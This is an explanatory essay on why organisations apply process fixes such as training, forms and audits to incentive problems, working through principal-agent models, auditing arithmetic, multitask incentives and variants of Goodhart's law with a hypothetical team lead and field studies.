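# Why organisations keep proposing process fixes for incentive problems

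## Execution problems and payoff problems

Organisations often respond to a recurring failure by changing a procedure. When faulty products keep reaching customers, or nurses keep missing a safety step, managers add a training course, a checklist, a form or a review. These can work well if the staff did not know what to do or lacked the means to do it. They tend to achieve little if the staff knew what to do and could have done it, but stood to lose by doing it. Organisational economists, who study how organisations coordinate people with interests of their own, treat these as different failures with different remedies.

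An *execution problem* is a failure that occurs because people cannot do what the organisation wants or do not know how. A *payoff problem* occurs because people who could do it are better off not doing it. "Payoff" here means everything a person gains or loses by an action, including pay, promotion, effort, blame, standing among colleagues and satisfaction in the work. A *process fix* changes procedures, training, tools, forms or reporting, but leaves what people gain or lose by doing what the organisation wants largely the same. A *payoff fix* changes who gains or loses, and how much, when someone does or does not do it. A payoff fix need not involve money; for example, a manager could stop blaming staff for the faults they report.

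### What it takes for an action to happen

Economists usually call the parties a *principal*, who wants something done, and an *agent*, who acts for the principal and has interests of her own. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives examples from ordinary working life, where managers depend on their staff, clients on their lawyers, patients on their doctors and company boards on their chief executives.

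For the agent to take an action, she must be able to do it, which takes in knowledge, skill, time and tools. It must also leave her no worse off than anything else she could do instead. Holmström's basic model takes her ability for granted and concentrates on her payoff. The agent picks a level of effort e, at a personal cost c(e). The principal cannot see e. He sees only a result x, which depends partly on luck, and pays her s(x). Write u for the value she places on her pay and E for the average over good and bad luck. Her expected net gain from effort e is then V(e) = E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e), and the principal can get that effort from her only if

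V(e) ≥ V(e′) for every other effort level e′

and

V(e) ≥ U,

where U is what she could get elsewhere. The inequality with e′ in it expresses *incentive compatibility*, the condition that the wanted action is also the best one for the person who must take it. The inequality with U keeps her from turning the job down. A generous fixed salary will satisfy the condition on U and do nothing for incentive compatibility, since she collects the salary whether she makes the effort or not.

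Holmström met this problem in his first job, before he had a theory of it. As a planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, he had to collect data from its 20 to 30 factories for a large mathematical model meant to help top management decide where to invest. Some of the trouble was in execution, since the quality of the data varied and factories that depended on each other disagreed about the figures. There was also gaming, as the people who supplied the data wanted to know which numbers would bring their own factory its share of the money. After some months he advised the company to give up the project. A better data form might have settled some of the disagreements, but the factories would still have had the same stake in the answers.

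### Not wanting to and not knowing how

Garicano and Rayo (2015) make nearly the same distinction in *Why organizations fail*, a survey of large organisational failures. In their account, agents fail to act together because they "do not want to" or because they "do not know how to". They attribute unwillingness to private information and to promises that nobody can be sure of, which leave people free to follow their own preferences. They attribute not knowing how to the limits of human reasoning, since even willing people have finite time and attention and cannot work out every problem or make themselves precisely understood.

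In 1994 two US Air Force jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over a no-fly zone in Iraq, killing the soldiers and civilians aboard. The Army and the Air Force used the same acronyms for different places and did not share the codes that identify aircraft as friendly. This was close to a pure execution problem, because nobody gained by the mistake and a common set of codes is the obvious remedy.

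The FBI before the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a different sort of case. Field agents had to divide their time between leads that would help solve their own cases and joint work on broad patterns that might prevent an attack. Solving a case is individual work, which is generally easier to measure and reward than a share in a joint effort. Garicano and Rayo hold that the bureau's decentralised structure, which had served it well against ordinary crime, was crucial to the intelligence failure. Training agents to spot patterns would have left them with about as much reason to favour their own cases. Garicano and Rayo present such cases as parables and warn that hindsight makes failures look more predictable than they were, so neither case establishes how common each kind of problem is.

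*What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) makes finer distinctions. It examines why good management practices spread so slowly, even though in a typical American manufacturing industry a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Managers may not know that they are behind. They may know but have no idea what to do. They may know what to do but lack an incentive to do it. Or they may know what to do and try hard, but still fail to get the organisation to do it.

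Gibbons and Henderson are most interested in that last possibility, which complicates the two-way split. They explain it through relational contracts, which are shared understandings about who will do what and what each will get in return. Courts can't enforce these understandings because they depend too heavily on the details of a working relationship. Workers may doubt that managers will keep their side and decide that extra effort is not worthwhile, which is a payoff problem. Or they may not understand what the managers are promising, which is an execution problem. Since the managers are willing and informed in either case, one has to identify whose action is missing before classifying the problem.

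### Mechanism design

Economists also call a payoff problem a mechanism-design problem. *Mechanism design* is the study of which rules and rewards lead self-interested people with private information to a desired outcome. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, describes it as the engineering side of economic theory, because the theorist starts from the goal and works back to an institution that would reach it, if there is one. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, says the theory adds incentive constraints to the resource constraints that classical economists recognised, because individuals "will not share private information or exert hidden efforts without appropriate incentives". On this view, a plan can be unworkable because people have no reason to make the effort it requires, just as it can be unworkable for lack of materials.

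Maskin counts procedures among mechanisms, so a new procedure can be a payoff fix. In his example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants oil if they care mostly about the present and gas if they care a good deal about the future, because in each case that fuel is both consumers' first or second choice. Alice and Bob know which is true, but the authority does not. The natural procedure is to ask them, follow their answer if they agree and toss a coin if they differ. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases, so she always says they care about the future. Bob always prefers oil, so he always says they care mostly about the present, and the authority has to toss a coin every time.

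Maskin replaces the question with a choice. Alice picks "top" or "bottom" while Bob picks "left" or "right", and the pair of picks settles the fuel:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

When the present matters most, Bob ranks nuclear power first, then oil, coal and gas, so he does better with "left" whatever Alice does. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power in this case, so she picks "top" and they get oil. When the future matters, Alice ranks nuclear power first, then gas, coal and oil, so she does better with "bottom" whatever Bob does. Bob now prefers gas to nuclear power, so he picks "right" and they get gas. The authority gets the right outcome in both cases without paying anyone or learning anything in advance. It has only changed what follows from each answer, so that Alice and Bob reach that outcome by acting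 on their own preferences.

### The team lead and the review

In a hypothetical firm, a team lead is supposed to review a product before its release. The review is worth 50 to the firm. She would gain 2 in standing and satisfaction from doing it, but lose 3 in effort. She would also lose 7 in bonus, because the review delays the release and the firm pays the bonus for meeting the release date. Her net payoff would be 2 − 3 − 7 = −8, compared with 0 if she skips the review, so she skips it. The firm forgoes 50 because the review would leave her 8 worse off, and 7 of that 8 comes from the firm's own bonus rule.

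Suppose the firm decides that she lacks skill and trains her. The training cuts her effort from 3 to 1, but she would still net −6 by reviewing, so she still skips. Even perfect training would fail, because she would net −5 if reviewing took no effort at all. The training does change her payoff, by 2, but it is still a process fix because it leaves the 7 unchanged.

The firm then requires her to sign a form confirming that she has reviewed the product. A missing signature lowers her payoff by 10, and the trouble of filling in the form falsely lowers it by 1. After the training, her payoff is −6 if she reviews and signs, −1 if she signs without reviewing, and −10 if she leaves the form blank, so she signs without reviewing. The firm now has all its signatures but the same number of reviews as before. The penalty of 10 is a payoff fix for signing, but the scheme adds only 1 to her incentive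 to review, because reviewing saves her the trouble of faking the form. Audits that compared signatures with actual reviews would change her payoffs.

Suppose the firm instead drops the sign-off and changes the bonus so that delays due to a review no longer count against her, which removes the 7 from her payoff. If she has had the training, she nets 2 − 1 = +1 by reviewing, so she reviews. If she has not, she nets 2 − 3 = −1, so she keeps skipping the review.

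| What the firm does | Her net if she reviews | Her best alternative | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8 | 0 (skip) | Skips |
| Training | −6 | 0 (skip) | Skips |
| Training and sign-off | −6 | −1 (sign falsely) | Signs without reviewing |
| Delays excused | −1 | 0 (skip) | Skips |
| Delays excused and training | +1 | 0 (skip) | Reviews |

### When the two kinds of fix need each other

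A *binding constraint* is the obstacle you have to relax before relaxing the others can change the result. If a bakery has one oven and idle bakers, hiring another baker won't produce more bread. The bonus rule is the binding constraint for the team lead. While it stands, no amount of training will get the product reviewed. Lifting it is not enough, though, because her effort then becomes the obstacle. Nobody in a real firm has the numbers laid out like this, so finding the binding constraint takes some work.

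This makes it risky to judge a fix by trying it alone. A manager who pilots the training sees no new reviews and may conclude that training is useless. Another manager, who pilots the bonus change on untrained staff, also sees none and may conclude that incentives don't matter. Both would be wrong, because reviews happened only when staff were trained and delays were excused.

How much she needs the training depends on how large the payoff fix is. She would review without any training if the firm excused delays, paid her a little more than 1 for each review, and could tell a real review from a pretended one. But no reward helps if she is unable to review the product at all.

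A randomised experiment in Tanzanian schools produced a pattern much like the team lead's. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) compared schools that received grants, schools whose teachers received incentives, and schools that received both. After two years, grants alone had made no difference to test scores, and incentives alone showed some signs of a positive effect. Schools with both programmes made significant gains, larger than the two separate effects added together. *More School Resources, Better Teacher Incentives, or Both to Improve Student Learning*, a summary of the trial by the poverty research centre J-PAL, suggests that extra resources may achieve little by themselves because teacher effort is low; high rates of teacher absence are common in several low-income countries. The parallel is imperfect because a grant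 gives a school resources, whereas a process fix usually gives people instructions or skills. But both affect what people are able to do, and an evaluator who had tested only the grants would have concluded that they didn't work.

Evidence from industry supports the same conclusion, though the cause is less certain. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, studied thirty-six similar steel production lines at seventeen companies. Lines that combined incentive pay with teams, flexible job assignments, employment security and training were substantially more productive than lines with narrow jobs and strict work rules. In an earlier working paper, they reported that adopting any one practice alone had no effect. But the companies chose their own practices, so the lines with the full set may have had other advantages too.

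Experts can underestimate how well the two kinds of fix work together. *Teaching and Incentives* reports a randomised experiment on adults' knowledge of COVID-19 in Mozambique that tested both teaching, through feedback targeted to the learner, and payments for learning. Experts surveyed beforehand predicted that the two would largely substitute for each other, but the results showed substantially more complementarity than predicted.

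## Moral hazard: why unobserved procedures go unfollowed

The team lead could sign for reviews she never did because nobody at the firm could tell a real review from a fake one. Economists call this *moral hazard*. It arises when an agent's action has costs or benefits for other people who cannot observe it. Insurers often face it, since a householder whose policy covers every burglary in full has less reason to lock the windows.

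The problem can arise even when other people see the action. In *Contract Theory* (2016), its account of the work that won Holmström and Oliver Hart the Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that an action may be hard to describe in advance or impossible to prove in court afterwards. The lead's colleagues may know that she skips reviews, but that doesn't help the firm if none of them will say so.

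### The hidden-action model

The conditions V(e) ≥ V(e′) and V(e) ≥ U describe what the agent will agree to do. Holmström's full model adds what the principal wants. He chooses a level of effort e and a payment rule s(x) to

maximise E[x − s(x) | e]

subject to those two conditions. In words, he wants the largest average result that he can keep after paying her, but only from effort that she would choose for herself and on terms that she would accept. Economists call the condition on U the *participation constraint*. Because of it, if he asks for more effort, or makes her pay less certain, he has to make it up to her, so these burdens end up costing him.

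A written procedure tells the agent what level of effort the principal wants. If it doesn't change her pay, her costs or the principal's information, every term in the model stays the same, and she'll follow the procedure only if she would have chosen that effort anyway.

The problem would disappear if the principal could see e, because he could pay the agent a fixed wage for the right effort and penalise anything else. It would also disappear if luck played no part, because he could then infer her effort from the result. A third solution is to sell her the project, if she is indifferent to risk and has enough money to buy it. She would pay a fixed fee, keep the whole result, and weigh the costs and benefits as an owner does. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring the agent adds nothing when she is indifferent to risk, or when no uncertainty remains afterwards about how her action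 led to the result. A team lead who owned the product would review it even without training, because 50 is far more than 8. But few team leads could afford to buy the product, or would want to risk their savings on it.

### Why strong incentives are costly

Most people would rather have 100 for certain than toss a coin for 0 or 200. An agent with this preference is *risk-averse*, and pay that depends on luck is worth less to her than its average. To give her a strong incentive, the principal must tie her pay closely to a result she only partly controls, and then compensate her for the uncertainty.

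Holmström works this out for a simple payment rule, s(x) = αx + β. Here β is a fixed salary and α is the share of each extra unit of output that she keeps. Output is her effort plus luck, and luck has variance σ². If r measures her aversion to risk, the uncertainty in her pay costs her ½rα²σ². She raises her effort until the cost of a little more equals α. The share that leaves the two of them best off in total is

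α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where c″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more burdensome.

Suppose c(e) = e²/2, so that c″ = 1 and her effort equals α. If luck plays no part, she should keep everything she adds. If rσ² = 4, she should keep only a fifth. If the principal still insisted on α = 1, she would produce 1 unit of output at a cost of 0.5 in effort and 2 in risk, leaving the two of them together 1.5 worse off than if she had done nothing. A firm can therefore sensibly choose weak incentives even when it understands that people respond to incentives.

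The evidence on this trade-off is mixed. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, some studies find that chief executives have stronger incentives where their performance is easier to measure, while others find the reverse or no relationship. One difficulty is that less risk-averse people may choose riskier work. In a study of farming contracts in Renaissance Italy, the less risk-averse tenants grew the riskier crops, and the data supported the theory once the researchers accounted for this.

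When paying for results is expensive, employers can use rules instead. Holmström argues that many of the bureaucratic rules people complain about serve this purpose. An employee who works at home and earns only a small share of what she produces will spend too much time watching television or working on her own projects. Her employer can remove those alternatives by making her come to the office. This rule works because he can easily see whether she is there, whereas a rule that she concentrate would be much harder to enforce.

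### Which reports are worth having

Since the principal cannot see effort, he may look for other evidence of it. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) proved the *informativeness principle*, that an additional signal y can improve the contract if and only if it provides information about what the agent did beyond what the result x already provides. Shavell's *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979) independently proved one direction, that informative signals are valuable.

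Formally, y is worthless when the joint probability of x and y splits into two parts:

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x).

Because h does not depend on e, once the principal knows the result, the probability of each value of y is the same whatever the agent did. Paying her according to y would therefore be like paying her by coin toss, which would add to her risk without giving her more reason to work.

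A *deductible*, the part of a loss that an insured person pays herself, illustrates the principle. Suppose good locks make a break-in less likely but have no effect on how much a burglar takes once inside. Whether a break-in happened is then evidence about the locks, and the size of the loss adds nothing to it. Holmström concludes that the householder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest, however large. With a deductible of 500, she pays 500 whether she loses 2,000 or 20,000. A more detailed claim form might help the insurer settle the loss accurately, but it would give her no more reason to fit good locks. If her precautions also limited the damage, the size of the loss would be evidence about them, and her share should depend on it.

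The team lead's signature fails this test. The firm gets the same signature whether or not she reviews the work. A blank form would be informative, but the penalty of 10 ensures that she never leaves one. An audit that compares the signature with traces of work, such as test results or marked-up drafts, would separate real reviews from false ones.

Some reports are useful even though they don't directly measure effort. Holmström's 1979 paper describes a repairman whose care affects how long a machine is likely to run. The machine can also break down because of a component he can't control. If the firm can learn which component failed, it should pay him more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. A form that records the cause of each breakdown helps the firm separate his work from his luck, but a form certifying that he took care would not.

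Even an informative report changes nothing unless some consequence depends on it. Holmström's proof assumes that the principal gets the signal free and uses it in the contract. If managers file the report and treat everyone alike, the agent's payoffs stay the same. The consequence can be informal. Holmström observes that employees want to impress their superiors, so merely changing the accounting system can have a large effect on what they do. But the lead's manager sees her signature whether or not she follows the procedure, so following it doesn't help her impress him.

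The informativeness principle establishes only that an informative signal has some value, which may be less than the cost of collecting it. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, found that whether a measure belongs in the contract also depends on how severe the control problem is. When an agent has several tasks, it can even be better to ignore an informative measure of one of them. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely regarded as the most robust result in the field. However, Holmström's original proof used a condition on small changes in the agent's effort instead of comparing every possible effort level, and this condition does not always rule out a large change. The team lead has only a few options, so one can compare them directly.

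### How much auditing the sign-off needs

After training, a real review costs the lead 6 and signing falsely costs her 1. Suppose the firm now audits a share p of the sign-offs and fines her F whenever it finds a false one. If the audits are accurate and she weighs the fine by its probability, signing falsely costs her 1 + pF. She reviews if

1 + pF > 6, or pF > 5.

With a fine of 20, the firm must audit more than a quarter of the sign-offs.

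| Share audited | Cost of signing falsely | Trained lead (review costs 6) | Untrained lead (review costs 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Signs falsely | Signs falsely |
| 20% | 5 | Signs falsely | Signs falsely |
| 30% | 7 | Reviews | Signs falsely |
| 40% | 9 | Reviews | Reviews |

Raising the audit rate from zero to 20% produces no extra reviews. The response would be more gradual in a firm with many leads whose costs differ. To get reviews, the firm must audit more than 35% of sign-offs, but training lowers that threshold to 25%. If the penalty for a blank form were 4 instead of 10, a lead facing a 30% audit rate would stop signing.

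Once the threat of an audit gets her to review, the auditors find nothing wrong. A manager might take a year of clean audits as a sign that the firm could safely cut them to 20%, and the false signatures would return.

The audits also make her job worse, because she was losing 1 by signing falsely and now loses 6 by reviewing. If she could do nearly as well at another firm, she may leave. The firm can prevent this by raising her fixed salary by 5, which leaves her incentive to review unchanged. A review is worth 50 to the firm, so the raise is worth it. Excusing the delays would be simpler, since a trained lead would then review without any audits.

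Audits take time, and the firm could do fewer if it raised the fine. With a fine of 200, it would need to check only slightly more than 2.5% of sign-offs. Holmström's 1979 paper describes the limiting case, in which an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough if the check reveals the action exactly and the principal can set any penalty.

A firm can also do fewer audits by investigating only after a serious fault reaches customers. Suppose this happens with 12% of unreviewed products and 8% of reviewed ones. A lead who skips the review then has a 12% chance of being caught, and a fine of 42 is just enough to deter her. Random audits of 12% of sign-offs would need the same fine, but the firm would have to open 12 files in every 100. If it investigates only after faults, it opens 8 once she is doing the reviews, because reviewed products have fewer faults.

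### What makes audits fail

The lead pays the fine of 20 for a false signature only if someone audits it, the auditor reports it and a manager imposes the fine. If auditors check 30% of signatures and the other two steps always happen, her expected fine is 6, barely above the 5 that the scheme needs. If auditors report fewer than five in six of the false signatures they find, she goes back to signing falsely.

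Auditors may have their own reasons to find nothing. An auditor might be a colleague who will need the lead's help next month, or a manager who would have to explain why his department was skipping reviews. If such auditors report only one false signature in five, the lead's expected fine is 4 even when they audit every sign-off. More auditing cannot solve this, because the auditor is also an agent whose effort nobody sees. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) recounts how the administrators of a scheme to monitor nurses' attendance in one Indian state undermined it.

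Company boards can have the same weakness. The informativeness principle implies that a chief executive's pay should not depend on industry-wide luck, which can be filtered out, for instance, by comparing the firm's performance with that of its competitors. Many contracts don't do this, though firms with a dominant shareholder do it more often. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that, without such an owner, the chief executive may be able to take control of how his own pay is set.

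Even audits by honest auditors may not change behaviour if no punishment follows. Litschig and Zamboni worked with Brazil's federal audit agency, which randomly chose 120 municipalities and raised their annual chance of an audit from about 5% to about 25%. The share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. The quality of primary health care did not measurably change, although patients were reporting closed clinics and absent doctors. Officials who broke procurement rules risked fines and prison, and they had to document each step of a purchase. Health workers risked at most their jobs, and they could dispute a patient's complaint that the clinic had been shut. Litschig and Zamboni think these differences explain the result, but they had no data on the punishments that followed the audits.

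Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied village road projects in Indonesia, where the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to 100% in some villages. Independent engineers estimated what each road had actually cost, and Olken compared this with what the village reported spending. In villages without the extra audits, about 28% of the spending on roads was unaccounted for. Making an audit certain cut this by around eight percentage points, but about 20% was still unaccounted for. Missing spending fell as much in villages audited only after construction as in those also audited during it, which suggests that the threat of an audit mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

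The Indonesian auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages they visited. The paperwork was informative, since villages with better administrative scores had less money missing. But most of the findings concerned missing receipts or irregular tenders, which rarely proved theft. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and voters could punish him without the evidence a court would require. In those villages, only about 6% of the money was missing.

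Sometimes the evidence is too noisy to assign blame fairly. Suppose the firm stops auditing reviews and instead fines the team lead for each serious fault that reaches a customer. Reviewing lowers the chance of a fault by only four percentage points, from 12% to 8%, so the fine must exceed 125 to outweigh the 5 she saves by signing off without reviewing. A lead who reviewed every product would still pay an average of about 10 per product in fines, despite trying to prevent the faults. The firm would have to compensate her for that and for the uncertainty, and her manager might well be reluctant to fine someone who had probably done her job.

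Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch 90% of false signatures but wrongly condemn 10% of genuine ones. If the lead is audited, reviewing now lowers her chance of a fine by 80 percentage points instead of 100. With a 30% chance of an audit and a fine of 20, reviewing saves her an expected 4.8 in fines. That is less than the 5 she needs to make reviewing worthwhile, so she signs falsely.

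Safety procedures are especially prone to this problem. Holmström observes of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that successful exploration is easy to measure, while strict compliance with safety rules is hard to monitor. A short delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry almost no risk, so people under pressure are tempted to accept it. Most such delays do no harm, so a year without accidents is weak evidence that people followed the rules.

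## Goodhart's law: what happens when compliance is measured

Managers who cannot see whether people follow a procedure often count something they can see, such as training courses completed, forms filed or support tickets closed. Each count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A proxy may work well as long as nobody gains or loses by it. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once an organisation rewards or controls people by it. For example, the team lead's signature was worthless as evidence because the firm penalised blank forms.

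### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with bank deposits, so it limits deposits to restrain spending. Banks and their customers then find other ways to lend and borrow, and deposits no longer predict spending.

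The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about examination performance. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording in 1996 and Strathern with popularising it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social statistics, now known as *Campbell's law*. The more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The last part goes beyond Goodhart. If teachers drill their pupils for a test, the scores become less informative and the teaching may also get worse. The usual citation for Campbell is from 1979,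 but Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably came first. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) writes that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently.

In the same year as Goodhart's paper, the management scholar Steven Kerr published an essay called *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities, which hope that professors will teach well but reward them for research. Universities reward the work they can count, and professors sensibly respond to that reward. This can happen without any measure ceasing to work, because nobody ever thought that publications measured teaching.

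### Two tasks and one bonus

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employee has several tasks and her employer can measure only some of them. Imagine a safety inspector who spends t₁ hours a week visiting sites and t₂ hours making sure that the sites correct the faults she finds. Both tasks are essential. Without visits she has no faults to pursue, and without follow-up the visits achieve nothing. Suppose the number of faults corrected each week is

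√(t₁ × t₂).

She likes the work enough to do ten hours of it for a fixed wage, but finds each hour beyond ten more burdensome than the last. If she works T = t₁ + t₂ hours in total, her burden is ½(T − 10)². Only the total matters to her, so on a fixed wage she will divide her time as her employer asks. Splitting the ten hours evenly gives √(5 × 5) = 5 corrected faults.

Her employer now pays her a bonus of 2 for each hour of visits, which the site logs record. Her gain from the bonus, after the cost of her effort, is

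2t₁ − ½(t₁ + t₂ − 10)².

An hour of follow-up tires her as much as an hour of visits but earns nothing, so she stops doing follow-up. She adds hours of visits until the effort of another hour would cancel out the bonus for it, which happens when T − 10 = 2. She therefore works twelve hours, all on visits, and corrects √(12 × 0) = 0 faults. Her employer pays an extra 24 and gets a record number of visits.

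| Pay | Hours of visits | Hours of follow-up | Faults corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wage plus 2 per hour of visits | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Wage plus 2 per hour of either task | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A smaller bonus wouldn't help, because the inspector will drop follow-up as long as visits pay more. If the employer cannot measure follow-up, the best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom prove that this holds even when the agent is indifferent to risk, so this reason for weak incentives is separate from the cost of uncertain pay. It also holds when the proxy is perfectly accurate, so the inspector would still drop follow-up even if the site logs were right to the minute.

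The result depends on her being willing to work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work, up to a limit. If she would do nothing on a fixed wage, her employer would get no faults corrected with or without the bonus, and so would lose nothing by trying it.

It also depends on the two tasks competing fully for her time. Often they compete only in part, and then some bonus is worthwhile. Write B₁ and B₂ for the value of one more hour of visits and of follow-up, and k for the hours of follow-up she gives up when she does one more hour of visits. Leaving risk aside, the best rate of bonus for visits is

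α₁ = B₁ − kB₂.

If an hour of visits is worth 10, an hour of follow-up is worth 12, and each extra hour of visits displaces half an hour of follow-up, the employer should pay 10 − 6 = 4 for each hour of visits. If follow-up is worth 20, the employer should pay nothing for visits. If one task makes the other easier, the employer should pay more than 10.

Holmström and Milgrom use the model to explain some puzzling contracts. Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while such clauses are common in commercial construction. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, but homeowners often can't, and a builder in a hurry would have less time for detail or advice. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that the reason could plausibly be that homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify any deadline.

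Fast-food chains show a similar contrast. A franchisee pays at most 10% of sales in royalties and keeps the rest, whereas the manager of an almost identical company-owned store typically has no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects her equipment bears the loss because she owns the store, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus could neglect it and leave the company to pay for the damage. People who buy a franchise may also differ from those who take a salaried job, so the contrast is only suggestive.

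The team lead's original bonus created the same problem. The firm could see the release date but not the quality of a review, so it rewarded her for meeting the date, and she skipped the reviews. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis of job design suggests another remedy: separating easily measured tasks from the others and assigning them to different jobs. The firm could keep the release bonus for the lead and give the reviews to a colleague who has no stake in the date. If the colleague's other payoffs were the same as the lead's, he would review once trained, just as she would if the firm excused delays.

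### Baker's measure of distortion

Many proxies capture only part of the goal. The economist George Baker found a way to measure how much a firm loses by basing pay on one. In Holmström and Milgrom's summary of his early model, an imperfect proxy leads the agent to put effort in the wrong places, and the employer responds by offering weaker incentives. Baker later expressed the idea geometrically.

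Suppose an engineer on a help desk can do two things, repair the causes of faults (a₁) or answer customers one at a time (a₂). Each unit of effort on these raises the goal by f₁ and f₂, and raises the proxy by g₁ and g₂. Draw (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) as two arrows from the same point. Distortion depends on the angle θ between them, where

cos θ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (|f| × |g|)

and |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. If the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1, and whatever raises the proxy raises the goal in the same proportions. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0, and effort that the proxy rewards does nothing for the goal on balance.

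To see what this costs, suppose the engineer's effort costs him ½(a₁² + a₂²) and the firm pays him b for each unit of the proxy. He chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The value he creates, less the cost of his effort, is then

b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²|g|².

The firm does best with b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/|g|², which yields ½|f|² cos² θ. A proxy with no distortion would yield ½|f|², so the firm can get at most a fraction cos² θ of that value.

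Suppose a unit of repairs is worth 4 and a unit of answering is worth 3. The number of tickets closed rises by 5 with each unit of answering and does not change with repairs. The cosine between this measure and the value of the work is 15/25 = 0.6, so even the best bonus for closing tickets captures 36% of the possible value. A customer survey that rises by 3 with each unit of repairs and by 4 with each unit of answering has a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, so the best bonus based on it captures about 92%. If the firm used a measure with a cosine of zero, the best bonus would be zero.

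Rewarding a proxy can fail to advance the goal even if the two have moved together closely in the past. For example, closing tickets on time may correlate strongly with customer satisfaction because, when there are few faults, engineers can clear the queue and customers are happy. If a manager sees the correlation and starts paying engineers for closing tickets on time, they will do more of whatever closes tickets, which may have little to do with what satisfies customers.

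### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together as Goodhart's law.

*Regressional* failure is due to luck. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scorers means choosing partly for luck. Suppose a firm ranks its teams by their scores on a quiz after safety training, and half the variation in scores reflects knowledge and half is chance. A team that scores 20 points above average probably knows only about 10 points' worth more than the average team. If the firm holds that team up as a model, the team's score will usually be lower the next year. This happens even when no one cheats, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem.

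*Extremal* failure occurs when someone pushes the proxy outside the range in which its link with the goal was observed. A firm may find that staff who complete five training courses a year make fewer mistakes than staff who complete none. It has no evidence about what will happen if it then requires thirty. The courses may take up time staff would have spent practising what they learned. The measuring instrument can also fail at extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that gives low readings in winds stronger than it was designed for.

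In *causal* failure, the person in charge acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks the proxy's link with the goal. Help desks that close many tickets may have satisfied customers because experienced engineers both close more tickets and satisfy more customers. A manager who sets the software to close every ticket after two days raises the count without making the engineers more experienced.

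*Adversarial* failure requires someone else with different aims. An engineer whose bonus depends on tickets closed can divide one complaint into three tickets. Staff at the bank Wells Fargo with sales targets to meet opened accounts that customers had not asked for. When an incentive produces the behaviour, people often call it a *cobra effect*, after a story about colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred them to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant doubt that the story is historically accurate. They also note that people who already have their own aims can exploit a measure without a reward, once they know how officials will use it. A contractor who wants to save effort might learn which parts of a site the inspector checks and take care only there.

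These mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different responses. Better statistics can reduce the effect of luck on quiz scores, for example, but they won't stop engineers from splitting tickets. Only adversarial failure is a payoff problem in itself, and the other three could occur even in a firm of perfectly loyal employees.

### When pushing harder helps, and when it harms

If every proxy is imperfect, managers need to know how hard they can optimise for one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a simple case where someone ranks many options by a proxy and keeps only those at the top. The proxy equals the goal plus an error that is independent of the goal. They found that the answer depends on how common extreme errors are.

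| Errors in the proxy | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Normal (the bell curve), with a normal goal | It keeps rising |
| Exponential, with a goal that has a maximum | It rises, then levels off |
| Power law, with a goal that has a maximum | It rises, then falls |

A *power law* here means that extreme errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. An option with an enormous score therefore probably has an enormous error. Weak options need larger errors than good ones to reach the top group, and under a power law, the larger the error an option needs, the further its score tends to exceed the cutoff. As a result, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. As selection gets stricter still, the average value of the goal falls back to what a random choice would give.

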